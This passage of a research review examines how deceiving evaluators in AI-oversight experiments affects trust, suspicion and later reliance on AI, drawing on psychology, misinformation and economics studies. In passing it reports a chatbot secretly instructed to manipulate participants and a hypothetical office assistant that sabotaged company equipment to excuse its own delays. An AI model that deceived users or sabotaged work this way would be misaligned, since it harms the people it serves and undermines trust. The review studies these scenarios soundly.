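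Participants also trusted the language model more than the human, but they gave these ratings while they still thought it was a person. The researchers then revealed that one partner had been an AI, asked participants to guess which, and gave the answer. The remaining questions covered participants' surprise, whether they had been convinced, and what they had liked and disliked about the partner, but not how much they trusted AI. One participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real", which conveys shock but does not show whether this person would trust a chatbot less at work.

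A rating would have been hard to interpret anyway. The participants had trusted somebody they thought was human, so the reveal might have made them warier of strangers online rather than of AI assistants. The debriefing also mentioned that romance scams had caused more than $4 billion in reported losses in the United States, and any later distrust of AI could have come from that figure as well as from the deception.

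The guesses do suggest another effect of learning the truth. When participants expressed doubts that the language model was human, it convinced nearly all of them that it was. But 20 of the 22 participants picked it out once they knew that one partner was an AI. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, because oddities that people had excused during the week now looked like clues. Choosing between two known candidates is also much easier than suspecting a machine unprompted. If evaluators who learn about fake outputs similarly feel in hindsight that they had noticed something wrong, they may become overconfident in their ability to catch an AI's mistakes.

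### Judging every AI by one

The fall in general trust in AI that Smith and colleagues found is an example of spillover. Other research suggests that people readily judge AI systems as a group, even when they have read about only one.

In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), 720 people read a short description of an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues got in trouble because their own work suffered. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software in the approved way. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to behave immorally and how likely such assistants were to do so in general.

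The chatbot's misconduct raised its own rating by 1.90 points compared with the harmless version, and the rating of chatbot assistants in general by 1.19. When the assistant was human, the assistant's own rating rose by 2.63 points and the rating of human assistants in general rose by 0.82. The difference between the two general increases could be due to chance, so this experiment found spillover for both groups but no clear double standard.

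The double standard appeared in a second experiment, with 684 people. The assistant now had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general rather than just assistants. Ezal's misconduct worsened people's moral views of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but did not change their views of humans when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as outsiders and therefore as more similar to one another than humans are.

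Differences in experience could also explain the result. People have met many humans, so one more bad example changes their opinion of humans little. Most have used far fewer AI systems, so a single bad case can change their opinion of AI more, just as 20 fake outputs change a beginner's estimate of accuracy more than an expert's. If this explanation is right, spillover should shrink as people gain experience with AI, though it might persist if they continue to see all AIs as alike.

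Fake outputs usually contain mistakes rather than misconduct, so research on failures is more relevant to evaluators. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on failures in public services, such as the allocation of government benefits. People generalised from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one person's failure to other people. With this many experiments, the result is unlikely to depend on the details of one invented scenario. But members of the public judging a government's AI may generalise more than specialists who have used several systems and know that they differ.

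### From one task to the next

Knowing how much of a belief about accuracy carries over helps in estimating how much spillover might affect reliance. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's outputs in advance and set a different fixed accuracy for each task. Participants chose whether to accept the AI's output or do the work themselves, and reported how accurate they thought the AI was.

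People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 percentage points higher than another person's at the end of one task typically began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. These beliefs were the main influence on whether people accepted the AI's output.

Suppose the same proportion applies to a loss of trust caused by fake outputs. In the earlier example, an evaluator expected a system to be right 80% of the time, then lowered that estimate to 60% after seeing 20 fake outputs, half of them wrong. If 30% to 40% of this 20-point fall carried over to the next system, the evaluator would expect that system to be right 72% to 74% of the time. This is just below the 75% threshold, so they would check all of its outputs.

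If a debriefing led the evaluator to give the fake outputs only 30% of their original weight, the estimate for the first system would be 69%, still below the threshold. But the expected accuracy of the next system would fall only to about 76%, and the evaluator would accept its outputs. An imperfect debriefing could therefore prevent a change in reliance on other systems even if it did not fully restore trust in the system the experiment discredited.

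This calculation probably exaggerates spillover between different products, because participants used the same AI for all three tasks. The relationship between their beliefs could also partly reflect temperament, since someone optimistic about AI will tend to give high estimates for every task.

Biswas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which people worked with several unrelated algorithms on prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use the others. Richardson and colleagues call this the "one bad apple" effect and link it to people losing confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together, which is broader than doubting one program's accuracy.

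Recovery may also be slow. Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified. In the earlier example, an evaluator whose estimate had fallen to 69% needed 20 real outputs, 16 of them correct, to return to 75%. If each output counted only half as much, the evaluator would need 40. But such weak updating would also limit the initial damage, because the fake outputs would have lowered the estimate less.

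### Whether the explanation should stop the spillover

One system's failure is evidence about another only if the same cause might affect both. A wrong diagnosis could reveal a weakness that many medical programs share, such as too few examples of a rare disease in their training data. But if a researcher typed in the wrong diagnosis, it is not evidence about other programs. A debriefing that identifies the cause should therefore reduce spillover to other systems, though how much depends on the kind of deception.

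| Kind of deception | What the debriefing shows to be false | What evaluators have still learned about other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Invented AI | That a real system made the errors | Nothing |
| False label of authorship | That an AI wrote the advice | Nothing |
| Misstated accuracy | The accuracy figure, and any altered outputs | How a real system performed where nobody altered its outputs, and that stated accuracy can mislead |
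| Secretly misled model | That the model made the errors unprompted | That a real model can mislead people when somebody tells it to |

In the first two cases, trust in other AI systems should return to where it started. In the last case, some loss of trust may be reasonable, because companies and criminals can also give a model hidden instructions. But evaluators should become more doubtful about a system's purpose and who controls it, rather than about how often it makes unintentional mistakes.

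Smith and colleagues' results partly fit this distinction. Their participants knew that the chatbot had been acting on instructions, and they lost more faith in the honesty of AI assistants than in the usefulness of the assistants' advice. People who had concluded that AI is bad in general might have lowered both ratings equally. But the chatbot's main fault was dishonesty, so the honesty rating might have fallen more than the usefulness rating even if nobody had mentioned the instructions.

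Other evidence suggests that an explanation may not be enough. The participants who read about the office chatbot had never used it, and many probably assumed the story was made up, yet it still changed how they rated chatbots in general. The firefighter students kept part of a general theory even after learning that researchers had invented both cases behind it. An evaluator who has decided that AI fails on unusual patients could also keep some of that belief after the deception is revealed.

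The results from the manipulative chatbot therefore apply most directly to experiments that secretly instruct a real model, and they may overstate the spillover from an invented AI. Nobody appears to have tested this by showing people identical errors and then telling some that the system was real, some that researchers had instructed it, and some that it never existed. If people reason as the table suggests, the last group should trust other AI systems as much as people who never saw the errors. All three groups should remain more distrustful than those people if belief perseverance is strong.

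## When lower trust is a mistake and when it is a lesson

The fourth premise is that any change in trust that carries over makes people rely on AI less well. This can happen, for example when someone starts checking outputs that are nearly always right. But an evaluator who finds out they missed convincing errors has also learned something about their own work, and may do it better.

### What a debriefed evaluator should believe

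Suppose an evaluator reviews 40 outputs, 20 of which contain planted errors, and misses 12 of those 20. After the debriefing, the evaluator no longer has any reason to think the system is wrong half the time, because the researchers chose that rate. But the evaluator's judgements were real even though the errors were planted, so it is still true that they missed 12 of the 20 and that errors like these can fool them.

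An evaluator who mixed up the error rate and the score would expect far too many missed errors at work. In the session, 12 of the 40 outputs (30%) were errors the evaluator missed. If a real system is wrong 5% of the time and the evaluator still misses 60% of errors, they will miss about 30 errors in every 1,000 outputs. If they applied the session's 30% instead, they would expect to miss 300.

The score is also imprecise. An evaluator who catches 8 of 20 errors could easily have a long-run detection rate anywhere from 20% to 60%.

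Lower trust is a useful guide only if the planted errors resemble real ones. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced radiologists rated 81.3% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. These radiologists could fairly conclude that a wrong suggestion can lead them away from the right answer, but not how strongly a real product would do so. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI product was simulated.

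Planted errors that are subtler than real ones make the score misleadingly low, and crude ones leave evaluators overconfident.

People can learn from the score without trusting AI less. A radiologist who discovers how easily a false "normal" sways them could start reading each film before looking at the program's result, and still think as highly of the program as before.

### Practising with a machine that fails

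Training with deliberate failures can test whether seeing a machine fail teaches people to supervise it better. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, taught 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated assistant raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the assistant could fail. For half of them, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and after each 20-minute unit the researchers told them how well they had detected faults. For the other half, the assistant handled all ten faults correctly.

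The test that followed lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The assistant first stayed silent at the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures in training. At the second silent failure, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one unexpected failure as the second had from training. These percentages are rough, because each group had only about ten students.

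The assistant misdiagnosed the last fault. The training did not help with this, and 74% of all the students carried out the wrong repair. A fifth of those who did so had looked up all the information they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), in which the assistant gave false diagnoses during training. Those students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when the assistant reported no problem. In both experiments, the students became warier only of the function that had failed. Other research had found that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another, and people often generalise from one AI's failure to AI as a whole. The students may have been more discriminating because they had spent hours with the assistant and knew exactly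 what it had got wrong. A specialist who receives a precise debriefing is in a similar position.

The training also made the students work harder. While nothing was wrong, those who had experienced silent failures requested information 19 times a minute, compared with 14 in the other group. The extra effort was worthwhile because the assistant later failed about as often as it had in training. Fake outputs may not reflect how often a later system fails. If planted errors in 30% of outputs teach an evaluator to check constantly, and the evaluator then works with a system that is wrong 1% of the time, the same effort will bring far less benefit.

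That habit could fade slowly. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an automated aid's failures affected its users more strongly than good experiences did.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that experts show it as well as beginners. The spacecraft experiments are more encouraging in one respect, because failures taught the students to check for problems. But some who checked still could not interpret what they found, so more suspicion would not have helped them.

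### Suspicion and discrimination

*Signal detection theory* separates becoming more suspicious from becoming better at spotting errors. It assumes that each output gives an evaluator some impression of how wrong it is. Bad outputs look worse on average, but some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. On a graph, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for good outputs and one for bad.

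The evaluator rejects every output that looks worse than a certain point, called the *response threshold*. A more suspicious evaluator has a lower threshold, and so rejects more bad outputs but also more good ones. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the evaluator is guessing. The larger it is, the better the evaluator can tell good outputs from bad ones, wherever the threshold is. The formula is

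d′ = *z*(share of bad outputs rejected) − *z*(share of good outputs rejected),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1.

In an earlier example, an evaluator at first accepted 95% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones, and could then change in one of two ways. The table shows those figures as rejection rates.

| | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | d′ |
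|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 40% | 5% | 1.39 |
| Afterwards, if more suspicious | 60% | 25% | 0.93 |
| Afterwards, if better at spotting errors | 70% | 7% | 2.00 |

The more suspicious evaluator catches 50% more errors than before but has become worse at telling correct AI output from incorrect output. A study that counted only the caught errors would make this look like an improvement.

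### Six months after a fake-news study

News research offers a rare long-term test of what people retain from a deception after researchers reveal it. In May 2018, a week before Ireland's referendum on abortion, people read four true stories about the campaign and two that researchers had invented. The debriefing showed them the invented stories again, marked as false. Six months later, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues compared 630 of these people with 474 new recruits (*Fool Me Twice*, 2020). Both groups read four stories and said whether they remembered the events.

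| Story | Remembered by people deceived earlier | Remembered by new recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, used in the earlier study: illegal campaign posters | 14% | 21% |
| Invented, new: an apology by Facebook | 9% | 16% |
| True, new: remarks by the Pope | 15% | 25% |
| True, new: a memorial in Dublin | 79% | 78% |

The people who had been deceived were harder to fool, even by an invented story they had never seen. But they were also less likely to remember the Pope's remarks, which were real.

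The formula for d′ gives a rough idea of whether the earlier participants had become better at telling true stories from invented ones. Comparing the new invented story with the true one about the Pope gives a d′ of about 0.3 in both groups, which would mean the earlier participants were just more cautious. Comparing it with the true one about the memorial gives 2.1 for the earlier participants and 1.8 for the new recruits, which looks like a real improvement. One invented story and two true ones are too few to decide between these readings.

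Another result suggests that the earlier participants had become more cautious rather than better at spotting fake stories. When the researchers told everyone that some of the stories might be fake, 78% of the earlier participants and 75% of the new recruits picked out the invented Facebook story, a difference that could be due to chance. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the new recruits had been fooled more often at first because they did not know that the research was about fake news.

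The earlier participants had also learned a very specific lesson about the poster story. The story had two versions, one for each side of the campaign. Among people who saw the same version again, 13% remembered it, whether or not it suited their views. Among those who saw the other version, 23% remembered it if it suited their views and 8% if it did not. The debriefing seems to have stopped people from favouring a version that suited their views, but only if it was the exact version the debriefing had exposed. An evaluator who learns that one diagnosis was fake may likewise be no better protected against the next fake one.

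### Training that makes people doubt everything

Some researchers try to teach people to recognise false news in general. In the browser game *Bad News*, players spread misinformation to gain followers and learn six common tricks, such as impersonation and emotional language. Players get much more instruction than evaluators get from a debriefing, so if the game only makes them generally more suspicious, a debriefing is unlikely to do better.

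*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Because players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing, earlier reports had concluded that the games worked. The reanalysis found that when the true and false items were comparable, players were no better at telling them apart than before. They had started to rate all news as less reliable.

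Four student teams in Canada found the same with 353 new participants, who played either *Bad News* or Tetris. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports that belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations among *Bad News* players, and belief in true posts by 0.51. The study the teams were replicating had used 18 false posts and only three true ones, and had focused on the false ones. An oversight experiment that reports only how many planted errors people catch would likewise miss a drop in their trust in correct answers.

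Milder measures can also cause general doubt. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong social media posts that contained fact-checks, tips for spotting bad information, or news coverage of misinformation. In the United States and Poland, most of these lowered belief in true claims, but none had a clear effect in Hong Kong.

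In the American results, fact-check posts that focused on who had made a claim lowered belief in false claims about three times as much as belief in true ones. Posts with standard news coverage about the dangers of misinformation lowered belief in both by nearly the same amount. A debriefing that tells participants only that some outputs were false is more like that coverage than like a fact-check. But in Poland, even the fact-checks did not clearly improve people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

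Hoes and colleagues surveyed their US participants again after a week, and all the effects had disappeared. If suspicion caused by a debriefing faded as quickly, it would matter little for an evaluator's later work. But those participants had only read two posts, a much weaker experience than being fooled repeatedly and then finding out.

The developers of these games and their colleagues answered the criticism with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It combined 33 experiments involving 37,025 participants and found that both games and short videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group.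 If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of them would not correct it.

The critics have since published another negative result. An earlier study of 1,002 people in India had found a clear improvement after *Bad News*, but everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set might have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the sets for half of them. Neither discrimination nor general suspicion changed significantly.

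Practice with feedback might help people tell true from false, but the results are mixed. In an experiment by Leder and colleagues (2024), which Seabrooke and colleagues summarise, general suspicion rose by 0.35 standard deviations among people who only played *Bad News*. Among those who also did exercises with feedback, suspicion rose by 0.16, and their ability to tell true news from false improved very slightly, by 0.06. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, had people practise on examples of true and false news and found that they got no better at telling them apart.

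Good training can probably improve discrimination somewhat, given the size of the combined analysis. Ordinary debriefings are less promising because they rarely teach evaluators what real errors look like or let them practise on new cases.

The share of fake material in an experiment may also matter. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) varied the proportion of false headlines that 2,735 people judged. Those who saw a higher proportion came to trust the news less and became more overconfident. An evaluator who sees many fake outputs could similarly end up too suspicious of AI and too sure of their ability to catch its mistakes.

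However, news readers and AI users may need opposite corrections. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined data from 194,438 people and found that they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. More suspicion would worsen this imbalance. Many AI users have the opposite problem, like the students who kept following an adviser that was always wrong, so more suspicion could help an evaluator.

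### What a lower threshold costs

Suspicion can be useful in some jobs even when it leaves discrimination unchanged. Suppose an evaluator with a d′ of 1.5 takes part in an experiment in which half the outputs are bad. The evaluator learns to put the threshold midway between the two curves, which is the best place for it when good and bad outputs are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. At this neutral threshold, the evaluator catches 77% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 23% of good ones.

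The evaluator then goes back to work and reviews 1,000 outputs, of which only 50 are bad. With the same threshold, the evaluator catches about 39 of the 50 and wrongly flags about 215 good outputs.

To find the best threshold for this job, consider how much more often a given impression comes from a bad output than from a good one. The evaluator should flag an output when this ratio is greater than

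(number of good outputs × cost of a false alarm) / (number of bad outputs × cost of a miss).

In the experiment, this ratio equals 1. At work, if both mistakes are equally harmful, it is 950/50, or 19, so an output has to look much worse before it is worth flagging. If the curve for good outputs is centred on 0 and the curve for bad outputs on 1.5, the neutral threshold is 0.75, and the best threshold for this job is 0.75 + ln(19)/1.5, or about 2.71.

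| Average result for 1,000 outputs | Threshold from the experiment (0.75) | Best threshold if both mistakes cost the same (2.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs caught | 38.7 | 5.6 |
| Bad outputs missed | 11.3 | 44.4 |
| Good outputs wrongly flagged | 215.3 | 3.2 |
| Total cost if each mistake costs 1 | 227 | 48 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 19 and a false alarm 1 | about 430 | about 850 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, an evaluator who keeps the experiment's threshold does nearly five times as much harm as one who adjusts it for the rarity of errors. But if a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the experiment's threshold is exactly right, and adjusting only for rarity about doubles the harm. The experiment's threshold is the better of the two whenever a miss is more than about 6.4 times as harmful as a false alarm.

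A person checking AI-written product descriptions for typing errors might be well below that figure, and a doctor looking for missed cancers well above it. Lower general trust, which Smith and colleagues measured after revealing that their chatbot was manipulative, could therefore harm one participant's work and improve another's.

The equal-cost case also shows that good reliance is hard to define. At the best threshold, the evaluator flags only about nine outputs in 1,000 and misses most of the errors. This careful review has a total cost of 48, compared with 50 for accepting everything unread, so by that measure an evaluator who stopped reviewing would do almost as well. Raees and Papangelis would not count such blanket acceptance as appropriate reliance, because the user is just complying with an accurate system.

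Better discrimination would help in either job, whichever kind of mistake is worse, because the evaluator would make fewer of both. If the experiment raised the evaluator's d′ from 1.5 to 2, a neutral threshold would catch about 42 of the 50 bad outputs and wrongly flag about 151 good ones.

The example depends on the evaluator learning the experiment's threshold and keeping it. Evaluators who get no feedback during a session may never learn it, and those who do learn it may soon abandon it if they get regular feedback at work.

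### Airport screeners and phishing tests

Some employers routinely deceive their staff and then tell them. At many airports, software adds pictures of weapons or explosives to the X-ray images of real passengers' bags, a practice known as *threat image projection*. Screeners know that this happens but not when. After a screener responds or lets the bag through, a message reveals that the threat was fake.

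Real bombs are so rare that a screener could work for years without seeing one and might come to assume every bag is safe. The inserted images make threats seem more common than they are, which should keep the screener's threshold for stopping a bag low. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one bag in a million contains a bomb and the software adds a threat to one bag in 50. A screener who sets the threshold for the inserted threats, and treats missing a threat and searching a safe bag as equally bad, will stop far more bags than the real danger alone would justify. That threshold is still right if missing a bomb is about 20,000 times as bad as searching a safe bag, and most people would probably say it is worse than that.

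The practice gives screeners few false beliefs about their equipment. They know about the inserted images in advance, and messages during screening show them which ones were fictional. If no message appears, the object may be real.

Simulated phishing is a less comfortable case. An employer sends staff imitations of fraudulent emails and records who clicks on the link. Those who click usually see a page explaining the test, but those who ignore the email may never learn that it was a test, so it mainly teaches the people who failed.

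Counting clicks has the same weakness as the early studies of *Bad News*. An employee who distrusted every email would get a perfect score while ignoring real invoices and requests from colleagues. To tell suspicion from skill, the employer would also need to count how often staff ignore or report genuine messages.

Phishing tests also differ from threat images in that they can harm the reputation of a real sender. A convincing test may imitate the company's own payroll or IT department, so an employee who becomes generally suspicious may doubt real messages that the job requires them to act on. A researcher who plants errors in a commercial chatbot that doctors already use creates a similar risk.

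## Whether deceived people distrust later experiments

Deception can also make evaluators distrust researchers, even if they keep using real AI as sensibly as before. That distrust could make the data from the next experiment misleading.

The effect on the data depends on what the evaluator doubts:

| What the evaluator suspects | What the evaluator might do | How the data would look |
|---|---|---|
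| The AI is fake | Give its outputs little weight | Underreliance |
| The stated accuracy is false | Check outputs that the stated accuracy would justify accepting | Underreliance |
| The cases or the stakes are not real | Accept outputs without bothering to check them | Overreliance |

An evaluator's behaviour in the laboratory could therefore differ from their behaviour at work in either direction.

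### A trust game against a hidden program

Economists have directly tested whether deceiving people in one experiment affects a later one. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, recruited 261 people, mostly undergraduates, from the list of a Berkeley laboratory that normally doesn't allow deception. The participants played a trust game in pairs. The first player received $20 and chose how much to send to the second. The researchers tripled that amount, and the second player decided how much to return.

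Of the 261 participants, 132 played against another participant. The other 129 believed they did too, but they played against a program that imitated how people had played in earlier sessions. While these 129 waited to be paid, the researchers told them the truth and asked them to sign a second consent form, which they all did.

Two to three weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to what looked like an unrelated study, offering $10 on top of the usual earnings. The new sessions took place three to four weeks after the first ones, and 142 people came.

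| Share who returned | Deceived | Not deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 51.2% | 58.3% |
| Women | 43.2% | 65.8% |
| Men | 64.6% | 48.2% |
| People paid for the last round, when earnings were lowest | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Receivers whose partner had sent them little | 54.5% | 86.7% |

The overall difference could be due to chance. Deception seems to have made women less likely to return and, less certainly, men more likely to, so the two effects partly cancelled out. Only the result for women remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

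Deceived people were also less likely to return if they had earned little. Jamison and colleagues suggest that these people may have suspected the researchers of rigging their payment too. The effect of deception did not depend on how many experiments people had taken part in before.

Those who returned divided $20 between themselves and a stranger, chose between safer and riskier lotteries, and played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The researchers expected deceived players to suspect that they were facing a computer again, and so to share less and betray more. They expected no difference in the lotteries, which involve no partner.

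The results were nearly the reverse. Deceived players kept an average of $14.92 of the $20, compared with $14.58 for the others, and 67.7% of them betrayed their partner, compared with 65.3%. Both differences could easily be chance. But the sample was small, and the betrayal result is compatible with anything from 13 percentage points less betrayal among deceived players to 18 points more.

The clearest difference was in the lotteries. The riskier lottery became more attractive with each of the ten choices, so a player who had switched to it had no good reason to switch back. Yet 13.8% of the deceived players switched back and forth, compared with 2.6% of the others. Jamison and colleagues think that some deceived players had stopped taking the research seriously. If so, they resemble an evaluator who accepts outputs without checking them because nothing seems to be at stake. But the percentages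 represent only nine people and two people. After correction for multiple comparisons, the result held only among women, and only by a lenient standard.

One difference did appear in a game with a partner, where people who had been senders in the trust game kept $15.44 of the $20 if the researchers had deceived them and $13.47 if not. The difference shrank and was no longer significant when the researchers left out players who had been unlucky in the first study, so it may reflect who returned rather than a change in behaviour.

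Jamison and colleagues discussed their findings with psychologists and economists, and each group thought the data supported what it already believed. Barrera and Simpson (2012) repeated the experiment, lost only 8% of their participants between sessions, and found no differences in behaviour, as Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser report in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* (2022). The two experiments suggest that a single deception about a partner has at most a small effect on how people play a few weeks later.

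### Expecting to be suspicious, being suspicious and acting on it

The wider evidence seems to conflict. Ortmann and Hertwig (2002), in *The Costs of Deception*, reviewed decades of psychological research and concluded that deception makes people suspicious, and that suspicion is likely to change the decisions of a significant number of them. Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019) found little sign of either effect. According to the Psychonomic Society, whose journal published their study, they recruited more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online pools to play games about dividing money. They did not deceive anyone, but asked participants how suspicious they were and whether they had been deceived in the past. Suspicious players behaved much like trusting ones, and a statistical comparison favoured no effect over an effect by more than 30 to 1.

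Both sets of findings can be right, because they partly concern different outcomes. Some of the studies in the 2002 review measured whether people expected to be suspicious. In an experiment by Epley and Huff (1998), students who learned that researchers had given them made-up feedback expected to be more suspicious in future than students whose debriefing left out the deception. Krupat and Garonzik (1994) questioned 255 psychology students and found that being deceived once was enough to make them expect more deception. These answers are predictions, and people may forget to be suspicious by the next experiment. Epley and Huff's students also considered psychologists in general no less honest than before.

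It is less certain whether previously deceived people are actually more suspicious in a later study. Krasnow and colleagues found that people who reported past deception were no more likely to express suspicion, either unprompted or when asked. But Rahwan and colleagues found more suspicion among online workers who reported past deception. Both results rely on people's own accounts of past deception, so anyone researchers had deceived but never debriefed would count as not deceived.

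The evidence that suspicious people *act* differently comes largely from experiments like Solomon Asch's, which tested whether people would conform to a group's wrong answer. Ortmann and Hertwig found 14 such experiments that compared suspicious participants with trusting ones. Suspicious participants conformed less in ten, and the two groups did not differ significantly in the other four. Suspicion was not necessarily the cause, because independent-minded people may be both more suspicious and less inclined to conform.

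But there is good reason for suspicion to matter in such experiments, because if the other people in the room are actors, their answers are no guide to the right one. By contrast, in a game about dividing money, a player who doubts the instructions still has to choose a division, and the payment may well be real. To make some participants suspicious, Rahwan and colleagues told them that a dice-rolling task was part of a study of "Juggling Clowns". These participants were more suspicious than the others, but no more or less honest about their rolls.

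Suspicion therefore probably changes behaviour most when people doubt the information they need for their decision. Oversight experiments resemble conformity experiments in that an evaluator has to decide how much weight to give someone else's answer, so the results from money games are only modest reassurance for AI research.

The effect of deception also seems to depend on how similar the experiments are. In two of the older studies that Jamison and colleagues describe, past deception changed behaviour only when the later experiment noticeably resembled the earlier one. Online workers were also more likely to tell Rahwan and colleagues that deception had changed, or would change, their behaviour in similar tasks than in different ones. A radiologist who has seen fake verdicts on chest X-rays would therefore probably be warier in another X-ray study than in a survey about chatbots.

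A real effect on behaviour can be hard to detect. Suppose a deception makes an extra 20% of evaluators suspicious in their next study, and their acceptance rate for outputs falls by 15 percentage points. The average acceptance rate across all evaluators would fall by only 3 points (0.20 × 15), so a researcher might easily find the rise in suspicion but miss the change in behaviour.

Ortmann and Hertwig found that participants generally behaved differently if they learned exactly what the deception was, or that it would definitely happen. Those told only that it might happen mostly behaved like people who had received no warning. The chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues fit this pattern. Their consent form mentioned deception, yet when students got no feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them about as often as one that had always been right. Perhaps vague warnings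 have little effect because many participants already assume deception is possible.

### People who take part again and again

Paid online workers have usually experienced deception already. In Rahwan and colleagues' second experiment, only 11% of the 1,209 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers reported no past deception. The most common answer was that they had encountered four different types.

These workers seemed more watchful, though they were no less honest in the experiment's task. They were 13 percentage points more likely to remember the study's stated purpose than workers who reported no past deception. They also spent longer on the debriefing page, an average of 13.4 seconds compared with 7.8. Even the longer time is too short to read much of an explanation of how false beliefs persist.

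Another deception may have little effect on people who already expect to be deceived. It might affect newcomers more, 31% of whom said they would lose trust in researchers if someone deceived them. But Rahwan and colleagues tested only false statements about a study's purpose, which the workers considered one of the least worrying kinds of deception. Inventing an AI or altering its answers could damage trust more.

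Psychologists have partly avoided the problem by recruiting beginning psychology students. In a survey of 242 American psychology departments cited by Ortmann and Hertwig, 93.4% recruited participants from introductory courses. Researchers who need radiologists have no such supply of newcomers and may have to recruit the same specialists repeatedly for very similar experiments.

Specialists also talk to their colleagues. *The Prevalence and Prevention of Crosstalk*, by Edlund, Nichols and colleagues, describes how past participants commonly tell future ones key details of a study. A single debriefed radiologist could make a whole department suspicious. Ortmann and Hertwig found no clear evidence that hearing about deception second-hand affects behaviour, but hardly anyone had studied the question.

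During an experiment by MacCoun and Kerr (1987), a participant had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the other five participants wondered whether the researchers had staged it, and the most suspicious of them had studied psychology since high school. An evaluator who sees a real model do something alarming during an experiment might likewise assume that the researchers planned it.

Suspicion may also grow as deception becomes more common. Ortmann and Hertwig cite a review of conformity experiments in which about 10% of participants reported suspicion until the mid-1960s, compared with 40% to 60% between 1967 and 1973. Deception in social psychology rose sharply over roughly the same period. The timing does not prove that deception caused the suspicion, since students were also learning more about psychology. Still, researchers who study AI oversight have reason to consider their field's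 reputation as well as the effects of any one experiment.

### How often people doubt that an AI is real

Recent experiments suggest that most participants believe researchers who tell them they are dealing with an AI. In Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide points worth money. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but all were human. At the end, 204 of the 2,227 people who answered the question (9.2%) said they had doubted that the opponents labelled as AI were AI.

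That figure is probably a little low, because about a quarter of the participants never faced an opponent labelled as AI. If all the doubters were among the roughly 1,690 who did, the share would be 12%. The labels also affected the bargaining, as players presented as AI earned about 18% less than those presented as human. Godazgar and colleagues do not report how the doubters played, so it is unclear whether the doubters treated the supposed AIs differently.

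People may be especially trusting if they have just used a real AI. In *A funny companion* (2025), some participants chatted with a real chatbot for three minutes before reading jokes they thought it was telling. The jokes came from a script the researchers controlled. Other participants read jokes supposedly told by a human. Across both groups, 63 participants later identified the joke-teller as the researchers had intended.

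Doubt can be correct, and doesn't always mean that earlier experiments have made someone too suspicious. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants believed that an AI was analysing moral dilemmas, but a hidden assistant was playing prerecorded messages in a robotic voice, so anyone who doubted that an AI was involved was right.

Doubt can also come from everyday life. In a British survey for *RealityTest* (2026), 301 of 503 people recalled being unsure whether they were dealing with an AI or a human. If participants are suspicious, researchers therefore cannot assume that earlier experiments caused it.

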